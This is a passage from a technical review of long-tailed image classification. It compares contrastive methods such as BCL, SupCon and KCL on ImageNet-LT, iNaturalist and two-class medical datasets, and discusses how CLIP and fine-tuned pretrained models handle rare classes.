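| ProCo | 66.5% | 38.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

On ImageNet-LT, BCL is 30 points more accurate on common classes than on rare ones, but this gap disappears on iNaturalist. There, BCL scores 1.1 points higher on rare species than on common ones, which is probably noise because the standard error for the common species is about 0.9 points. This estimate assumes three test images per species and that about a tenth of the species are common, as the group averages imply.

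Whether the small remaining gap favours common or rare species depends on the method. TSC does about 5 points better on common species, while PaCo does 8 points better on rare ones. But for every method with complete results on both datasets, the advantage of common classes is 23 to 38 points smaller on iNaturalist, so this difference must come mainly from the data.

BCL is 4 points more accurate on common classes in iNaturalist than in ImageNet-LT, and 35 points more accurate on rare ones. The number of training images can't explain why the gap between common and rare classes is smaller in iNaturalist, since rare species have between 2 and 19 images and rare ImageNet-LT classes have between 5 and 19. Harder common species can't be the main cause either, because BCL is more accurate on them than on common ImageNet-LT classes. This leaves unexplained how a network recognises a species from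 so few photographs.

A network may recognize rare species by using features it learned from their relatives. After training on thousands of photographs of common warblers, it has learned to detect wing bars and eye rings, which also identify the rare warblers. Liu and colleagues' half-image experiment showed that features can transfer in this way, but only tested self-supervised training. Photographs of one species may also vary less than photographs of an ImageNet class, although Van Horn and colleagues point out that sex, age and surroundings can change a species' appearance. Selection may also help, if the rare species that reach the dataset are those people can identify from a picture.

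Jeong and colleagues report the contrast but don't test these explanations. One could test them directly by cutting randomly chosen common species to ten photographs each and retraining. If accuracy on those species stayed near 70%, the collection as a whole would make small classes easy, perhaps through shared features. If it fell towards 36%, the naturally rare species would have to be easier than average. Observation alone can show that a method works on the mixture of rarity and difficulty that users will meet, but not what class size contributed, because no one has seen the same species with a different number of photographs.

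Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent between papers. For Kang and colleagues' classifier retraining, Jeong and colleagues list 70.2% on rare species, while *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* lists 63.2%. Both list 69.0% on common species, so rare species are 1.2 points higher than common ones in Jeong and colleagues' table but 5.8 points lower in the other.

FBCL leads BCL by 0.9 points overall on iNaturalist, compared with 0.6 on ImageNet-LT, even though iNaturalist has too many classes for their centres to form the regular simplex that motivates FBCL. This is further reason to think that the gain doesn't depend on reaching the simplex.

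### Two classes, one of them rare

Many real problems have only two classes, such as healthy and diseased. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, tested SupCon on seven two-class datasets. Three used iNaturalist photographs from 2021 and paired oaks with another order of flowering plants, bees with wasps, and hoofed mammals with carnivores. In these three, the researchers set the rarer class to 50%, 5% or 1% of the images (ρ = 1, 19 and 99) and kept the total number of images fixed. The other four were medical collections with their own class sizes.

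On the iNaturalist sets, each encoder was frozen and a linear probe was trained on a balanced sample of roughly 100 to 150 images. The first three columns of the table show balanced test accuracy averaged over the three sets, and the last three show the AUC on medical images.

| Method | ρ = 1 | ρ = 19 | ρ = 99 | Heart attack, ρ = 24 | Fractures, ρ ≈ 4 | Breast scans, ρ ≈ 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
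| Weighted cross-entropy | 78.1% | 62.2% | 60.1% | 72.4 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| SupCon | 89.3% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 61.9 | 84.8 | 75.1 |
| BCL | 91.6% | 80.5% | 68.5% | 74.0 | 84.9 | 90.5 |
| KCL, three positives | 87.4% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 75.3 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| Supervised Minority | – | 83.5% | 79.8% | 77.7 | 82.3 | 86.4 |
| Supervised Prototypes | 90.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 77.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |

SupCon fell from 89% to little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The probe's training data were balanced, so the drop came from the encoder. The paper is inconsistent about where SupCon drops below weighted cross-entropy, placing it at a rare-class share of around 20% (ρ = 4) in the main text and between 10% and 7.5% (ρ = 9 to 12) in the supplement.

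The usual measures missed this failure. They record the average distance between two copies of one image, or between images of one class, and a small distance counts as good. When every image lands on nearly the same point, all these distances are close to zero. Mildenberger and colleagues proposed two measures that compare distances:

- **Sample alignment accuracy** is the share of images whose two copies lie closer to each other than to a copy of any other image. It fell to about 0 for SupCon on the uneven sets.
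- **Class alignment consistency** takes the nearest 5% of copies around each copy and finds the share that belong to the same class. It fell to about 50%, as if the classes were mixed at random.

Across all datasets and methods, class alignment consistency explained 69% of the variance in probe accuracy, while the older measures explained almost none. This measure is nearly a nearest-neighbour classifier, so a strong relationship with probe accuracy is expected, but it also detects a collapse that the older measures score favourably.

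This collapse is different from minority collapse, and the theory of optimal class centres doesn't predict it. With two classes, SupCon's lower bound depends on a single angle and is lowest when the centres are at opposite poles, whatever the class ratio, but training doesn't reach that arrangement.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a batch has n copies, n_c of them from class c, and the temperature is low. If all copies share one point, each anchor's loss is about log n. If each class has its own distant point, the loss for class c is about log n_c. Writing p_c for n_c/n, separating the classes lowers the average loss by

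$$\log n-\sum_c p_c\log n_c=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy of the class distribution is 0.69 nats for two equal classes. It drops to 0.20 when the rare class has 5% of the images and to 0.06 when it has 1%. In the ten-class step set at ρ = 100 it is 1.67, even though each rare class has only 0.2% of the images. The five common classes in that set force the network to spread its representations out and learn useful features, which the rare classes can share. With only one common class, little besides the rare class pushes the representations apart, so a two-class problem can be harder than a ten-class one.

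Mildenberger and colleagues' own explanation begins with an untrained ResNet-50, which maps all images to nearly the same vector, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They prove that from this state, the gradient for an anchor is small when nearly all other images in the batch are its positives. This makes slow early training plausible, but it doesn't show that the network can never leave that state. Their bound on the gradient depends on the share of positives, not their number, so it also doesn't explain their finding that larger batches lowered accuracy.

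Two modifications of SupCon both encourage the common class to spread out. Supervised Minority uses SupCon for anchors from the rare class and the self-supervised SimCLR loss for those from the common class. Supervised Prototypes uses the SimCLR loss for every image and also pulls each image's embedding towards one of two fixed, opposite points until their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. At ρ = 19 and 99, Supervised Minority beat SupCon by 18 to 34 points and had the best result in five of six cases. Applying the labels only to the common class gave 52% on the plants at ρ = 19, so the labelled attraction within that class seems to cause the poor performance.

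KCL's good results are harder to explain, since on average it should pull images together much as SupCon does. Perhaps its random choice of positives keeps images from settling on one point, or gives more weight to the anchor's own second copy. A related test on the insects at ρ = 19 varied the share of common-class images that served as positives. Accuracy was 84% when none did, 80% when 90% did, and 63% when all did.

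The medical results agree with the controlled ones where the imbalance is strong. SupCon scored 10 points below weighted cross-entropy on the heart scans, the most uneven of the four collections, and at least matched it on the others. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, all methods scored between 98.7 and 99.8. But SupCon also trailed BCL by 15 points on the breast scans, which are nearly balanced, so imbalance is probably not its only problem. The heart labels also include heart attacks that happened after the scan, so some hearts labelled diseased may have looked healthy at the time, and no choice of loss would have let a classifier recognise them.

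### Image-text models and uneven web data

CLIP is a contrastive method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. An image's own caption is its positive, and the other captions in the batch are its negatives. To classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

In 2024, Wen, Zhao and colleagues counted how often ImageNet's classes appear in several web image collections (*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*). They found extreme imbalance, and largely the same classes were common in each collection. Yet CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how often the class appeared than a supervised network's did, and this dependence weakened as the collections grew.

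To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with their original web captions. More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and less biased towards common classes. But even with captions that only named the class, CLIP was less biased than a supervised network. They traced this to the way CLIP is trained in batches. A batch of 1,024 images contains only about 600 of the thousand classes, so CLIP never has to choose among all of them at once. When they made a supervised network choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias fell to about the same level, and subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

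Their account is that a rare class does better when most of its common competitors are absent. Bayes' rule gives a more exact reason for CLIP. The wrong captions in a batch turn up as often as they do in the whole collection, so the score that minimises the loss for image x and caption t is

$$s(x,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

plus a term that is the same for every caption. Dividing by p(t) is logit adjustment. For the blurry photograph in the earlier example, it turns training odds of 0.03 to 1 for "truck" back into 3 to 1, without anyone counting trucks. A supervised network gets this correction only if its competing classes are drawn in proportion to their frequency; drawing them uniformly leaves the frequency term in place.

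Correcting the threshold can't make up for what a model hasn't learned. When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to one image or none, CLIP trained from scratch failed on them too. A supervised network gave nearly the same weight vector to all 50 classes that had no images, which resembles minority collapse. CLIP did much better on these classes with a frozen text encoder from a large pretrained model. The supervised network also did much better when it was trained with fixed class vectors from that encoder and random subsets of classes. But the pretrained model had already been trained on such objects, so the classes were new only to the image encoder.

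For models trained on 400 million images or more, class frequency explains even less. The classes they fail on are well separated from most others but get confused with a few close neighbours. Balancing the classes can't fix some of these errors, because ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Many recent classifiers start from a pretrained model such as CLIP and adapt it to the uneven training set. How much of the model they retrain matters most for the rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, in its 2024 version, compared several options on ImageNet-LT, all with logit adjustment in the loss where there was training:

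| What was trained | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 69.2% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| Classifier only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| All weights | 82.2% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| A small, arbitrary share of the weights | 80.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Small added modules | 81.3% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining all the weights left the model 14 points worse on the rare classes than not training at all. As described earlier, full retraining draws the representations of rare-class training images together but leaves those of the test images scattered. Updating a small, arbitrarily chosen share of the weights avoided most of the loss, so how many weights are updated seems to matter more than which ones.

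Pretraining doesn't remove the bias towards common classes. A new classifier trained on CLIP's representations with plain cross-entropy was only 13.8% accurate on rare classes. Adding small trainable modules raised this to 33.7%, logit adjustment raised it to 61.7%, and starting the classifier from CLIP's text vectors raised it to 71.5%. Zero-shot CLIP didn't have this bias because it had never trained on the uneven labels.

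In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) reran the experiments with corrected code and again found that full retraining was less accurate overall (71.6%) than training only the classifier (73.6%). Their improved method reached 77.0% on ImageNet-LT after five epochs, matching the earlier version's result after ten. According to Jeong and colleagues, researchers do not fully understand how imbalance affects fine-tuning.

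High scores after pretraining are weak evidence that a method learns well from few images, because a class that is rare in the fine-tuning set can be common in the pretraining data. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at ρ = 100, the 2024 method scored 80.3% starting from CLIP and 89.1% starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet and shares several classes with CIFAR-100.

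iNaturalist is a somewhat better test, since zero-shot CLIP can usually tell a plant from an animal but does poorly at naming species. Starting from CLIP, Shi and colleagues reached 79.2% on the 2018 edition, about 8 points above BCL trained from scratch. Accuracy was 73.0% on common species and 80.8% on rare ones, so the pattern on this dataset is not peculiar to contrastive training from scratch.
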